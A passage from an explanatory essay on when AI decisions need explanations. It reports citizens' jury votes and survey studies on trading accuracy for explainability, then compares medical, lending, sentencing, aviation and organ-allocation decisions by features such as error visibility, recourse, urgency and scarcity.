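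They still think AI could help, for example by listing where the family and doctors actually disagree. Another proposal is a model that predicts what an unconscious patient would have wanted. If it relied only on what people of the same age and background prefer, it might be accurate on average, but it would ignore the patient's own values. A model trained on the patient's own writing or records might do better. With either model, the family would have good reason to ask what the prediction was based on.

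### What the public prefers

Members of the public don't necessarily agree that scarce organs call for explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing from experts and debating. They then chose between three systems for each of four decisions. The first system was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, the second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

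| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding how to deal with an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

*(Votes of the 36 jurors.)*

The jurors' comments help explain the pattern. They valued explanations for job applicants and offenders because these people could learn from them how to write a better application or stay out of trouble. They also thought the data in these areas were more likely to be subjective or biased. They cared less about accuracy in hiring because they doubted there was a single best candidate. A stroke patient, by contrast, mainly needs the right treatment quickly.

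The kidney vote is the most surprising, since a kidney is as scarce as a liver. One group compared getting a match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That is how it looks to the patient who gets the kidney, but someone who has waited three years and sees it go to another patient might want to know much more.

The jury study has other limits. In the health cases, jurors heard from people the decision would affect, including a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the other two they heard from professionals who would use the system. The study also set up the choice so that better explanations meant lower accuracy. The comparison between COMPAS and a two-factor model suggests that this may be false for predicting reoffending, so the eight jurors who chose accuracy over explanation for offenders might not have had to give up either.

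Asking people only whether they like explanations gives a different impression. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey didn't measure what they would give up to get it.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven survey experiments with 2,475 participants. People valued interpretable AI across many uses, and considered it more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they favoured accuracy more strongly under those same conditions.

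So the public seems to agree with Rueda and colleagues that explanations matter more when goods are scarce, but not that fairness requires them. This doesn't refute their argument, which is about what a hospital owes the patient who loses out. That patient may be owed reasons even if most people would rather have a slightly better match.

### Which features of a decision matter

Five features of a decision account for most of these differences.

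| Decision | Do errors show up later? | What can the person affected do? | Time available | Divides a scarce good? | Can developers test the system first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a mammogram | Mostly, through biopsies and later diagnoses | Ask for more tests | Days | No | Yes, in trials |
| Refusing a loan | Only among loans granted | Correct errors, improve their credit, apply again | Weeks or months | Not usually | Partly, on past borrowers |
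| Sentencing | Only among people released | Appeal | Weeks to years | No | Partly, on past offenders |
| Guiding a landing | Yes, at once | Passengers nothing, but the crew can take over | Seconds | No | Yes, in simulators and test flights |
| Allocating a liver | Only among recipients | Question the rule or the data | Hours | Yes | Partly, on past recipients |
| Ending life support | Hardly ever | The family can object | Hours or days | Sometimes | Poorly |

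The Validation View is strongest where errors come to light regardless of the decision. A woman whose cancer a model misses will usually be diagnosed eventually, and researchers can count her case. A borrower who is wrongly refused a loan never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid it, so researchers can't observe the mistake. The same is true of a defendant who is imprisoned but would have done no harm if released, and of a patient who is denied a liver transplant but would have done well with one. When a decision prevents people from seeing its errors, they have to rely more on examining the reasons for it, as they did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

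**Contesting or changing the result.** The borrower can use a reason to correct her record or pay off a card, and Rodríguez could have used the weights to show that a mistake mattered. A passenger can't use an explanation of the landing system during the flight. But giving people reasons they can act on can make scores less reliable. If borrowers learn that older cars lower their scores, some may buy newer ones on credit, which would raise their scores while making them less likely to repay. Explaining a landing system doesn't create this problem, because the runway's appearance won't change in response.

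When a decision is urgent, the explanation given at that moment must be short, but people can still find out more before or afterwards. A short cockpit warning is acceptable partly because certifiers have already examined the system and investigators can examine the flight recording later.

When a decision allocates a scarce good, people who lose out want to know how they compared with others, so an explanation of their own case is incomplete without the rule for ranking people. A refused borrower rarely needs this, because lending to her would not usually have meant refusing another applicant.

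Engineers can test aviation systems beforehand by simulating thousands of landings in fog. Nobody can run a trial that releases defendants at random, whether or not they are dangerous, to see who reoffends, or one that withdraws life support from patients who might recover.

These features can create conflicting requirements for an explanation. In a pandemic, a doctor may have minutes to decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator. The doctor has no time for a long explanation, but ventilators are scarce, and if the patient without one dies, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. Aviation's division of labour would suit this case. The hospital could publish the ranking rule in advance, give the doctor a one-line reason at the bedside, and keep a full record that the family and an independent reviewer could examine later.
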